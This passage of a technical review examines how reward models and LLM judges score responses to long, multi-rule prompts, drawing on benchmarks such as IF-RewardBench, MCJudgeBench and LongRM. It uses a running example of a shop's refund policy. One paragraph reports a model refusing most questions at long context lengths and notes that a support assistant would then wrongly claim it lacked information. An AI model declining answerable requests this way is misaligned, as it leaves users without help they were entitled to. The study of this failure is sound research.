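| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (classifier) | not tested | 0.133 |
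| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (classifier) | not tested | 0.124 |
| RRM-32B (judge trained for judging) | not tested | 0.072 |

With the checklist, people ordered about 88% of pairs correctly and Gemini-3-Pro about 80%. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may now be smaller.

All eight dedicated reward models scored below 0.2. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2, ordered about 57% of pairs correctly. Classifier reward models handled long inputs fairly well in some other tests, but here they did much worse than the strongest general models. The reward models had no checklist, so their scores aren't comparable with the human score of 0.755, because people had one. Gemini-3-Flash's score of 0.513, also without a checklist, is a fairer comparison.

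The choice of reward models also lowers the scores somewhat. One of the five classifiers was made for mathematics. Another, LMUnit, was designed to evaluate responses with "natural language unit tests", which resemble a checklist, but the researchers ran it without a checklist. The results show that these reward models rank responses poorly from the prompt alone, but not how well they could check a requirement stated separately.

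Skywork-Reward-V2 did far better on LLMBar-Adversarial, an older test with single-turn instructions, where it picked the better response in 88.1% of pairs, as good as DeepSeek-V3.2. Short-prompt bias would produce a large drop from simple instructions to demanding ones, but the two tests may also differ in how hard their responses are to tell apart. Training as a reward model doesn't appear to have caused the weakness, since Llama 3.1 8B, the general model of the same family and size, scored 0.000 when it compared pairs without a checklist.

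Every general model with results for both methods did worse without the checklist. Correlation fell by about a tenth for Gemini-3-Flash, about a third for GLM-4.6, and more than three quarters for Llama-3.3-70B. Wen and colleagues think the models had trouble identifying the requirements in complex instructions. That is plausible, but without the checklist the models also compared whole responses instead of judging individual requirements. Giving the checklist to a judge that compares pairs of responses would separate the two effects.

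Repeated judging helped less than it would if the errors were random. If each verdict were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, a majority vote over five runs would judge all 12 of the shop's rules correctly about 99% of the time. In the benchmark, five votes raised GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.422 to 0.484 and Qwen-3-32B's only from 0.285 to 0.296. Most of the mistakes evidently recur from one run to the next.

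The researchers also had 15 of the models choose the best of eight responses to 300 new instructions. Without a checklist, Llama 3.1 8B chose responses that met 79.6% of requirements on average, which is probably close to the result of random choice. Skywork-Reward-V2's choices met 81.7%, and those of GPT-5-mini, the best judge, met 85.7%. On a list as long as the shop's, the best and worst judges would differ by about three quarters of a rule per email.

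### Why plain accuracy misleads

The responses in IF-RewardBench met 74.6% of their requirements. A judge that always answers "met" would therefore be right 74.6% of the time, but it couldn't rank the responses because it would give them all a perfect score.

To expose this, Wen and colleagues report separate F1 scores for requirements that responses met and those they violated. The F1 score for violations is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported violations that are real) and recall (the share of real violations that the judge reports), so it is low if either is low. A judge that finds half of the real violations and is right in half of its reports scores 0.5.

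| Judge | F1 for requirements met | F1 for violations |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | about 0.85 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 |

Llama-3.3-70B is no better than the constant answer at recognising requirements that a response meets. The judges differ mainly in how well they detect violations, and violations also decide the ranking. A judge that misses B's wrong remedy gives A and B the same score even if its other 23 verdicts are right.

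Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, found the same problem with a finer set of labels. Their benchmark, released in May 2026, has 141 instructions with 653 requirements. They used a small model to write one response to each instruction, because stronger models would have made too few mistakes. Annotators then labelled each requirement "yes", "partial" or "no" for that response. The judges received the list of requirements. Since 555 of the labels are "yes", a judge that always outputs "yes" is 85.0% accurate, which is more accurate than eight of the 11 judge configurations the researchers tested.

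Their second measure, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rarer "partial" and "no" count as much as "yes". It changes the order considerably:

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 85.5% | 0.518 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 85.3% | 0.529 |
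| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 77.5% | 0.592 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.441 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less accurate than the constant answer but had the highest macro-F1. "Partial" was the hardest label, and most judges labeled these cases "yes" more often than "partial". A reward built on such verdicts would often give full credit for a rule the response only partly follows. Beyond these two benchmarks, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a constant answer matched the labels in HelpSteer2 more often than any of five judges did.

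### Conflicting layers and conditional rules

Without a checklist, most general-purpose models did worse on prompts that included earlier turns or a system prompt than on single requests. GLM-4.6's correlation was 0.359 on single requests, 0.263 with earlier turns and 0.189 with a system prompt. With the checklist, the strongest models did about equally well on all three types of prompt.

Much of the trouble with system prompts comes from 50 of the 247 instructions, which are taken from IHEval, a test in which the system prompt and the user often contradict each other. In one case, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark counts the response that follows the system prompt as better. On these 50 instructions, GLM-4.6 scored −0.568, DeepSeek-V3.2 −0.474 and Skywork-Reward-V2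 −0.489, so they usually preferred the response that obeyed the user. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini scored only 0.161 and 0.211.

If every instruction counts equally, it is possible to estimate the scores on the other 197 system prompts:

| Model, without checklist | Single requests | All system prompts | System prompts outside IHEval (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.589 | 0.489 | 0.57 |
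| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 | 0.208 | 0.38 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 | 0.189 | 0.38 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.153 | 0.039 | 0.17 |

The conflicts explain nearly all of the decline for these four models. A system prompt by itself seems to add little difficulty, at least at the lengths in this benchmark.

The judges' instructions may have contributed, because they said to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions better" without mentioning that system prompts take priority. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Skywork-Reward-V2 is a classifier and received none. The checklist avoids the problem by listing only the requirements that apply once someone has resolved the conflict between the system prompt and the user's instructions. Without a checklist, a judge might well reward an email for giving Ms Hale the firm date she asked for.

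Most general models did worse on conversations than on single requests, even though conversations have fewer requirements on average (4.5 compared with 5.5). Skywork-Reward-V2 did better on conversations, at 0.205, so earlier turns don't always make judging harder.

Wen and colleagues also found that judges had more difficulty with chained requirements, which list tasks to complete in order, and conditional ones, such as the shop's rule about remedies. Requirements about numbers and formats were easier to check than those about style or role-play.

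*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did not find that conditional rules were especially hard to judge. When four judges checked one requirement at a time, their accuracy on conditional rules was within two percentage points of their overall accuracy. This may be because a requirement written separately often states which condition applies, so the judge only has to check whether the response meets it.

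### Separating requirement count from prompt length

Wen and colleagues report that judges ranked responses less accurately as the number of requirements rose, except for a dip in accuracy at the low end, which they attribute to the IHEval conflicts. This doesn't isolate the effect of the number of requirements, because instructions with more requirements are usually longer, and the paper doesn't give prompt lengths or hold them constant. The benchmark also provides little evidence about prompts as long as the shop's, because only seven of its 842 instructions come from AGENTIF, the collection of long agent prompts.

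The three sets in MCJudgeBench separate the two factors better:

| Set | Instructions | Average words | Average requirements | Labels that are "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 48 | 39 | 2.7 | 92% |
| Hard | 52 | 60 | 6.5 | 87% |
| Complex | 41 | 228 | 4.5 | 76% |

The hard set has the most requirements, but its instructions are about a quarter as long as those in the complex set. If requirement count mattered more than length, judges should do worst on the hard set. Lee and colleagues don't report accuracy by set or by number of requirements. Even if they did, the comparison would need care because the complex set also comes from a different source and combines rules in more elaborate ways.

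The researchers report how often a judge changed its labels when it was given the same case five times. Most judges did this most often on instructions with only two requirements, and less often as the number of requirements grew. The researchers suggest that a longer list may divide the task into clearer pieces. However, stable labels on long lists are not evidence of accuracy, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

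Pan and colleagues come closest to varying the number of requirements while holding the prompt fixed. Judges saw the same instructions and responses but checked either one requirement per call or the whole list at once. The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and violated requirements, which gives a constant answer 50%. Both judges wrote out their reasoning:

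| Instructions | Qwen2.5-32B, one at a time | Qwen2.5-32B, whole list | GPT-4.1, one at a time | GPT-4.1, whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.4% | 69.9% | 82.2% | 70.4% |
| Multi-turn | 76.8% | 60.9% | 83.5% | 57.9% |
| With system prompts | 75.3% | 74.9% | 81.5% | 79.7% |

Checking the whole list at once lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for one judge and nearly 12 for the other. Both figures are probably too high. The researchers kept only requirements that four models had disagreed on when checking whole lists, so the test over-represents cases where that method fails. Many of the labels also come from models checking one requirement at a time, which may favour that method. In a sample of 160, human annotators agreed with the labels 85% of the time.

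The accuracy gap between the two methods doesn't depend simply on the number of requirements. The methods were nearly equally accurate on system-prompt items, even though most of those items come from the source with the most requirements per instruction in the benchmark, almost ten. The gap was largest on multi-turn instructions, which have fewer requirements. Wen and colleagues chose to check the whole list in one pass, citing their earlier finding that reasoning models do better that way.

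The judging method also affects how many requirements a response appears to meet. When three judges checked whole lists without reasoning, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of requirements as met, while GPT-4o marked 80% as met for the same responses. When the judges reasoned about one requirement at a time, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

None of these studies varied the reward model's training prompts, so they can't show whether short training prompts cause the errors. To isolate the number of requirements, a researcher could start the refund example with only the seventh rule and enough neutral text to match the length of the full list, then replace that text with the other 11 rules one at a time. A and B both meet those 11 rules, so A stays the right answer throughout, and any decline in accuracy would come from the added requirements. Running the test on two reward models that differ only in their training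 prompts would show whether short-prompt training makes the decline steeper.

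## What short-prompt training does to the finished model

A reward model's errors affect users only through the policy it helps train. Training on short prompts can harm that policy in two ways. First, the policy's training may include long prompts, but the reward model scores the responses to them inaccurately. Second, the policy's training may include few or no long prompts, so its behaviour on them depends on how well it generalises from short ones.

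### Wrong scores and missing prompts

The damage from wrong scores depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. If training continues until it reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the policy's probability of writing response y to prompt x is proportional to

starting model's probability of y given x × e^(r(x, y) / β)

This is the formula for DPO's implicit reward, rearranged. Suppose the starting model has the homeware shop's full prompt and can write only answer A, which offers store credit, or answer B, which wrongly offers a card refund. It writes A 80% of the time. The faulty reward model scores B one point higher, which multiplies the odds of B by e^(1/β):

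| β | Odds of B multiplied by | Share of answer B after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% |

The starting model offered Ms Hale the right remedy four times out of five, but after training with a weak penalty it would almost never do so. Developers usually stop training before the model reaches this limit, so the actual drop would be smaller.

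The second route can lead to mistakes even when every score is correct. A reward model should score B higher for the short demonstration prompt, and training on many such prompts makes refunds more likely. Since the same weights produce the response to every prompt, this tendency may carry over to the shop's prompt, where it is a mistake. Good tendencies such as courtesy may carry over too. Even a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent the mistake, because it never scores a response to a long prompt during training.

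If a developer adds long prompts to the policy's training, the policy no longer has to generalise from short ones. But if the reward model misjudges responses to long prompts, the policy now learns from wrong scores, so fixing the first problem can make the second worse. Best-of-N sampling can help to tell the two problems apart. If it picks worse responses to long prompts than random choice would, the reward model's scores are at fault.

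### Training on the answers a reward model picks

In *LongRM*, Tang and colleagues tested the first route with a small experiment. They took 4,000 prompts from LongMIT, a dataset of questions about long documents, with sequences of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The policy wrote two answers to each prompt, a reward model scored both, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the higher-scoring answer. This method is called self-distillation because the policy learns from its own output.

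They did this with an ordinary reward model and with a version of the same model that they had trained on long contexts. They then tested the resulting policies on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks:

| Policy | Before training | Ordinary reward model | Long-context reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.97 | 34.56 | 35.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.81 | 37.54 | 38.01 |

Both policies became slightly worse with the ordinary reward model and slightly better with the long-context one. Short-prompt bias would produce this pattern, but the results with the two reward models differ by only 1.3 points for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen. Tang and colleagues say their reward model "significantly outperforms" the ordinary one, but they report no repeated runs or margins of error.

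The gains also vary by task. If LongBench's six categories count equally, its synthetic tasks account for about four fifths of Qwen's gain and a little under half of Llama's. Qwen did slightly better with the ordinary reward model on code and on questions about single documents.

The training was brief, with 4,000 prompts providing about 250 updates of 16 examples each. Each prompt also yields only one choice between two answers, and if the answers are equally good, the policy learns nothing about quality from the choice. Reinforcement learning would use many more scores, so both good and bad scoring could have larger effects.

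Even a larger difference wouldn't show that short training prompts were the cause. The ordinary reward model for Llama was Con-J-Qwen2-7B, which accepts only 32,000 tokens, so most of these prompts wouldn't have fit in full. Qwen3-8B, which judged its own answers, is a general language model with no special training on short preference pairs. The long-context versions also had extra training as judges, including on 80,000 short comparisons.

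The experiment has no control in which the policy learns from a randomly chosen answer. Fine-tuning a model on its own output may lower its scores slightly however the answers are selected. The losses of 0.41 and 0.27 points could therefore mean that the ordinary reward models chose badly, or that their choices were no better than random.

In another run, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on the answers supplied with the dataset. The policy's LongBench performance fell during fine-tuning, so training on long prompts doesn't necessarily help if the answers are unsuitable.

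### When short training carries over

There is good evidence that the second route can be harmless. Meta found in 2024 that short-only DPO left Llama 3's long-context performance intact, and later work with other methods has produced similar results.

*LoongRL* (2025) describes training models of 7 and 14 billion parameters with reinforcement learning on inputs of 16,000 tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long inputs, these models performed well up to 128,000 tokens, while the comparison models declined sharply. They also largely kept their abilities on short inputs. The benefits of training can therefore extend to inputs eight times as long as those used in training. But 16,000 tokens is about 20 times the average whole prompt in Llama 3's preference data, so the result is weaker evidence about training on prompts of a few hundred tokens.

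Ordinary instruction data can also leave long-context ability largely in place. *Shuffle the Context* (2026) trained Qwen models on long inputs with a new method, then fine-tuned them for one epoch on Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset. The new method's advantage over standard long-context training grew slightly after fine-tuning. This comparison doesn't measure how much ability both versions lost, but a four-billion-parameter model with the standard training still scored 75.5 on RULER at 128,000 tokens and 64.4 at 256,000 after fine-tuning, so it kept a good deal of its long-context ability.

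*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open multimodal models, contains the clearest counterexample. Supervised fine-tuning at 16,384 tokens cut the eight-billion-parameter model's RULER score at 262,144 tokens from 54.8 to 8.3. Its scores on short contexts didn't change, so a developer who tested only short prompts would have missed the drop.

The Apertus team then added a fine-tuning stage at the full 262,144-token length. About 69% of its tokens still came from short-context data. The rest came from long-context data, almost all of it multimodal, and long text made up only 1% of the mixture. Evidently, training can repair long-context ability without dropping short examples.

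Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, propose a mechanism for this kind of loss. They studied hybrid models, which keep a few standard attention layers and replace the rest with layers that compress earlier text and need less compute. After fine-tuning on step-by-step mathematical reasoning, these models often lost the ability to find a fact placed in a long text. In one version of this test at 256,000 tokens, HypeNet-9B's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 9.4%.

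In a standard attention layer, two sets of weights, called query and key, determine how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Zhou and colleagues model a chain of reasoning as a sequence of steps in which each step depends only on the one before. Under this assumption, they prove an upper limit on the average size of the training signal for a pair of tokens τ positions apart:

signal ≤ C × e^(−τ / W)

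C and W are constants. If W were 172 tokens, their estimate of how far mathematical reasoning keeps repeating its own terms, the limit at 1,000 tokens would be 0.3% of its value at zero. Training would therefore adjust the query and key weights almost entirely for short distances, and these adjustments could damage links over long ones.

The signal also fades with distance during pre-training, so the fading alone can't explain why the later stage does harm. Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence with a repair experiment. In the standard attention layers, they restored the query and key weights from before fine-tuning, and they left the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged. For HypeNet-5B, this raised accuracy on a harder version of the test from 65.4% to 76.4% without further training, and the model's reasoning remained strong. At least part of the damage was therefore in those weights.

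Supervised fine-tuning comes before preference training and doesn't use a reward model. It could also cause a finished model's poor long-context score, so the score alone doesn't show that the reward model is at fault.

The different outcomes suggest several conditions for carry-over:

- The model should already handle long inputs well. Meta gave this condition for Llama 3, but it isn't sufficient, because the Apertus model lost an ability that it had.
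- The short stage should change the model only a little, as Meta's brief DPO stage probably did.
- The training inputs may need to be a reasonable fraction of the length in use. Inputs of about 16,000 tokens were enough for tests eight times as long in *LoongRL* but not for tests 16 times as long in *Apertus 1.5*, although the two projects also used different models and training methods.
- The architecture may matter. A hybrid model relies on a few attention layers for distant facts, so damage to those layers could be more serious than in a model that uses standard attention throughout.

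Like Meta's tests, most of these measure only how well a model finds and uses information in a long input. A model could pass them and still offer Ms Hale a card refund because its training had made refunds more likely.

### How current models handle many rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules at once. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but a program checked every rule, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

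The five models wrote 4,800 essays in all, or 160 for each model and number of rules. The table gives the share that followed every rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
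| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

At 80 rules, only four of the 800 essays followed every rule, three by Gemini and one by Qwen 27B. Real agent prompts in AGENTIF average about 12 requirements, so the first column is the closest to ordinary business use. In that column, the best models did well, but the weakest still broke at least one rule in about two out of five essays.

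Small, constant error rates explain only part of the decline. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each additional ten rules as reliably as the first ten, 77% of its essays with 40 rules would have been perfect, but only 23.8% were. The extra rules were also easier on average than the five fixed ones. Either the model followed each rule less reliably as the list grew, or the rules became harder to satisfy together.

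Some responses counted as failures for a different reason. When Eliav gave Gemini the rules as prose or a table, the visible response often contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules.

A second experiment varied the length of the text instead. The models answered questions about an invented world with thousands of named places, guilds and creatures. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model correctly recalled at least 98% of the facts in every format. A list of 80 short rules would be much shorter than that, so finding one fact in a long text was evidently much easier for these models than obeying many rules in a short one.

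As the text got longer, recall became less reliable and the models declined to answer more often. When a question contained a false statement about the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 89.6% of the time at 128,000 tokens, up from 0% at 2,000. A support assistant that behaved like this would tell Ms Hale it had too little information, even though the policy was in its prompt.

In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) spread the rules over a conversation. They tested 14 models on 1,245 tasks, each with one to three difficult format rules that a program could check, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. On average, the models completed 33.4% of tasks with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, so each added rule cut the completion rate by about 39%.

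The share of individual rules followed stayed between 33% and 40%, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is satisfying several rules together. Their task selection may have contributed to this stability, because they kept a task only if a strong model could satisfy all its rules within eight attempts. This filter probably removed more of the difficult combinations when there were more rules.

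They also tested requirements about meaning, such as keeping a persona, and used judge models to check the results. Models met 90.6% of these requirements, but the share of tasks in which they met every requirement fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three requirements to 28.3% for tasks with 15 to 20. The number of rules in the homeware shop's prompt falls between these two ranges.

Conversation length had no detectable effect between four and ten user turns, and models followed rules from the first turn as often as rules from the last. This is further evidence that models don't generally fail to use earlier parts of a prompt. But the paper cites another benchmark in which accuracy declined over 50 turns, so the result may not hold for much longer conversations.

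Older models had the same difficulty. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave ten models from 2024 and early 2025 the same 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions. They also had GPT-4o judge a set of responses that a program had already checked:

| Instructions | All followed, according to the program | All followed, according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
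| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

At least two thirds of the responses that GPT-4o passed must have broken a rule when the prompt had ten instructions, compared with at least 29% when it had five. A developer who used these verdicts as a reward for ten-instruction prompts would mostly be rewarding responses with violations, which is an example of the first route. Newer judges detect more violations than GPT-4o, but the example shows how adding requirements can make a reward less informative.

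Harada and colleagues also tested programming tasks with up to six rules about coding style. As the number of rules grew, the share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed fairly stable, but the share that followed all the rules fell. A demonstration that only ran the code would not show this decline.

### Limited capacity or a faulty reward?

A model may break rules because its training rewarded the wrong behaviour, or because it can't satisfy so many rules at once. The tests above can't distinguish these causes because they measure finished models whose training data is mostly unpublished.

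Kutomanov designed a task in which the model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. Every replacement is either right or wrong, so taste plays almost no part, and no rule affects another. GPT-4o mini could apply up to about 37 or 38 rules at once with 95% of its replacements correct. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to about 18 or 19 rules.

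A preference for polished writing can hardly explain why the model failed to replace a word, so the failure looks more like a limit on capacity. The result covers only one small model from 2024, which was probably trained on few such lists. Different training might have raised the limit.

Kutomanov also argues that adding rules to an ordinary writing task makes the task itself harder. All the rules apply to the same text, so each one restricts the ways to satisfy the others. In the programming tasks, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed a 79-character line limit 97% of the time when it was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. One of the other rules required a licence notice, and a single long line in that notice would have broken the limit. The steep decline in Eliav's essays may have a similar cause, because each essay had to fit more required words into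 a limited length.

Reasoning before answering helps, which suggests that the trained weights don't set a fixed limit on how many rules a model can satisfy. When Xu and colleagues turned on reasoning for Qwen3.5 27B, its share of fully correct tasks rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, and the 9B version's share rose from 16.0% to 28.0%. Responses grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. The models could satisfy more rules when they had more tokens to plan and check their answers, although training must also have taught them to use those tokens well.

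Some failures may come from losing track of a rule. In one experiment that Kutomanov reviews, rules accumulated over conversations of up to 20 turns. When all the rules were repeated at the end, the share that models followed rose by 22.3 percentage points. The models could evidently follow many of these rules and had no strong tendency to resist them, but didn't apply them when they were scattered through the conversation. The cause could be training with few long conversations or a general weakness in handling long inputs.

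The position of the rules provides weaker evidence. If models had seen too few system prompts in training, they might follow rules better when the rules are in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two of Eliav's five models by 5.1 and 6.6 percentage points, hurt two others by 1.8 and 8.7 points, and made no clear difference to the fifth. A general weakness with system prompts would have produced a more consistent pattern.

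The kinds of rules that a model breaks may be more revealing. If the problem is capacity, the model should miss rules that people would dislike about as often as equally difficult rules that they would welcome. If the problem is the reward, it should mostly break rules that conflict with general preferences. The homeware shop's model, for example, would promise dates and offer card refunds too often, but would rarely forget to invite questions. Developers could also compare the model before and after preference training. If these violations became more common, that would suggest the preference stage was responsible, while violations that were already common before it must have begun earlier.

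### An experiment to separate the causes

A controlled experiment would start by training four reward models from the same base model, with the same number of labelled comparisons. Only the prompts would differ:

| | One requirement | Twelve requirements |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 tokens | short and simple | short with many rules |
| About 6,000 tokens | long and simple | long with many rules |

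Researchers could match the four sets in topic, response length and label accuracy by using invented cases like Ms Hale's, whose correct answers they know. The neutral text that makes up the difference in length would have to look relevant enough that the reward model couldn't learn to skip it. As far as possible, each rule should govern a separate part of the response, to limit the problem that Kutomanov describes.

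Giving every set the same number of comparisons would isolate the effect of the prompts, but the long sets would cost more because long prompts take labellers much longer to read. A second version of the experiment could give every set the same number of paid hours, which would leave the long sets with far fewer comparisons. Developers could use this version to see which data is the better purchase.

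Next, the researchers would use each reward model to train copies of the same starting policy, once on short, simple prompts and once on long prompts with 12 rules, for eight runs in total. Two more runs, one on each kind of prompt, would use a program that scores every response correctly, to show how well the policy can do when the reward is right. All runs should have the same number of updates and stay about equally close to the starting model. The researchers would then test every policy, including the starting one, on the same new long prompts with many rules.

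Different causes would produce different results:

| Result on the new long prompts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The policy fails even after training on long prompts with correct scores | limited capacity, or too little training |
| It succeeds with correct scores but fails with scores from the reward model trained on short, simple prompts, while the one trained on long prompts with many rules works well | short-prompt bias in the reward |
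| It succeeds after training on long prompts with correct scores, but fails after training on short prompts with correct scores | poor generalisation by the policy |
| It does equally well after training on short or long prompts, with any of the reward models | short training carries over |

Several of these could be true at once, so the size of each difference would matter more than whether it exists. Comparing the two reward models trained on mixed sets, one with short prompts that contain many rules and the other with long, simple prompts, would show whether prompt length or the number of rules causes more of the harm.

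If about half of the responses follow every rule, the test would need roughly 1,600 prompts per policy to detect a difference of five percentage points between two policies. Training runs also vary by chance, so each should be repeated with different random seeds. Three runs each would make 30 in total. Small policies would need less compute, but a small model may reach its capacity limit well before 12 rules, so the researchers should first check that the chosen model can follow that many when trained with correct scores.

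## Training on longer and more demanding prompts

If a reward model does badly on long prompts because it rarely trained on them, the obvious remedy is to add more of them to its training data. They are hard to label, because people take a long time to read them and judge models often misjudge the responses. One workaround is to label a shortened version of each prompt.

### The LongRM recipe

Tang and colleagues begin with questions about long documents. They have weaker language models answer the questions, and they alter the text these models receive so that some answers contain mistakes. They then remove everything except the passages that matter for each question. A stronger model reads only those passages, the question and a reference answer, scores each response from 0 to 10, and explains the score. Finally, the researchers put the removed text back until the prompt reaches its target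 length, which can be 128,000 tokens, and keep the judgment the model made on the short version.

In the refund example, the shortened prompt might contain only Ms Hale's messages and the clause about damaged sale items. A strong model could easily identify that answer B offers the wrong remedy. The reward model would then have to reach the same verdict from the prompt containing the full refund policy.

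In the first training stage, the reward model learns to reproduce these verdicts and explanations. The paper lists 11,500 examples for this stage, covering multi-step questions, summaries, safety, chat and code.

The second stage trains the reward model to give verdicts that agree with its explanations. Several strong models score each response separately, and a majority vote decides which response is better. Cases without a clear majority are dropped. For the rest, the researchers keep an explanation that fits the consensus as the good output and two that don't as bad outputs. The loss for one example is

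−log σ(β × (good output's average log-probability per token − bad outputs' average) − γ)

The target lead for the good output is γ/β. The main text gives β = 0.5 and γ = 2.5, but the appendix swaps them. The appendix is probably right, because its values give a target lead of 0.2, meaning a token in the good output should be about 1.2 times as likely, on average, as one in a bad output. The main text's values would require it to be about 148 times as likely. This stage also includes 80,000 short comparisons to maintain accuracy on short prompts.

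The two stages use 2.43 billion and 1.32 billion tokens. The 11,500 listed examples, limited to 131,072 tokens each, contain at most 1.5 billion tokens, so to reach 2.43 billion, either the model saw some examples more than once or the list is incomplete. Training one model takes at most 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, excluding the computing time of the stronger models that supply the labels.

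### Gains and losses from LongRM

On Long-RewardBench, the average score of Con-J-Qwen2-7B rose from 27.5 to 43.7, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9. About two thirds of the gain came from the first stage. The table shows scores before and after both stages, in percent:

| Judge model | Whole benchmark | Pairs at 8K | Pairs at 128K | RewardBench (short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5 → 43.7 | 55.0 → 55.4 | 0.8 → 73.9 | 84.4 → 84.3 |
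| Selene Mini | 32.8 → 37.8 | 58.0 → 53.4 | 57.0 → 81.7 | 82.1 → 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0 → 40.5 | 50.3 → 52.4 | 49.6 → 80.9 | 70.6 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 → 43.9 | 48.2 → 51.8 | 25.2 → 87.0 | 81.5 → 78.1 |

The gains are very large at 128,000 tokens but almost zero at 8,000, which is closer to the length of the shop's prompt. Con-J-Qwen2-7B didn't improve at 4,000 tokens either. A good part of the overall gain probably comes from learning to produce a readable verdict on very long inputs.

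The average of 43.7, which includes the ranking items, may also be barely above chance. If the ranking score counts correct positions, random guesses in a readable format would average about 43.4 on the whole benchmark. After training, Con-J-Qwen2-7B was better than chance on pairs but still worse than chance at ranking.

Qwen3-8B lost 3.4 points on short prompts, mostly on difficult chat and reasoning. Tang and colleagues suggest that this happened because its score was already high and it is sensitive to unfamiliar training data. A high starting score can't be the whole explanation, because Con-J-Qwen2-7B started higher and lost only 0.1 points. The short comparisons didn't prevent the loss either. Qwen3-8B's score fell to 79.1 in the first stage and to 78.1 in the second, where most examples were short.

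Classifier reward models gained only two to three points. GRM-Llama3-8B rose from 47.6 to 50.5 and Skywork-Reward-V2 from 50.1 to 52.4. Skywork-Reward-V2 got worse on four of the seven kinds of pairwise task, although the paper describes the gain as an improvement across all tasks. Over all pairs together, the model picked the better response about 72% of the time both before and after training, so its gain came from the ranking items.

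Tang and colleagues think strong classifiers had little room to improve and needed more data. Another likely reason is that classifiers had no format problem to fix. Both classifiers scored higher before this training than any of the four judge models did after it.

### What if every rule matters?

The LongRM recipe assumes that a few passages determine the right verdict and that someone can find them before judging the responses. This is explicit in parts of its training data. In the summary tasks, tags mark one passage, and the judge is instructed to assess a summary of that passage and ignore everything else. In the code tasks, the researchers embed a short snippet in a large amount of unrelated code.

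In the shop's prompt, by contrast, all 12 rules apply to every email. A search for passages about a cracked lamp would find the refund clause but could easily miss "Do not promise a date". The strong model might then rate an email that promises store credit by Friday as better. Adding the discarded text back as filler restores the rule to the prompt, but the record still marks the offending email as better. Training on many such records would teach the reward model to ignore the rule, which is worse than never showing it the rule.

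The shop can fix this simply by always keeping the system prompt, since its rules are short. This doesn't help much with the long agent prompts in AGENTIF, where the rules can run to thousands of words and there is less irrelevant text to remove. Search errors also add up, as a judge's errors do. If the search finds each of 12 necessary passages 98% of the time, independently, more than a fifth of the shortened prompts will lack at least one.

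*S2L-RM*, a 2024 workshop paper, avoids any long-context training. A factual verifier compares each response with a reference response and keeps those close enough to it. An ordinary short-context reward model then scores the remaining responses, seeing only a short query, the reference response and the response to be scored. The paper reports accurate preference labels in preliminary experiments.

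This method assumes that the reference response contains all the information from the long prompt that the reward model needs for scoring. With answer A as the reference, the verifier could reject answer B because it offers a card refund. But answer A follows most of the shop's rules without stating them. Nothing in it shows that an email must stay under 80 words or apologise exactly once, so a warm 120-word email with the right remedy might still get the highest score.

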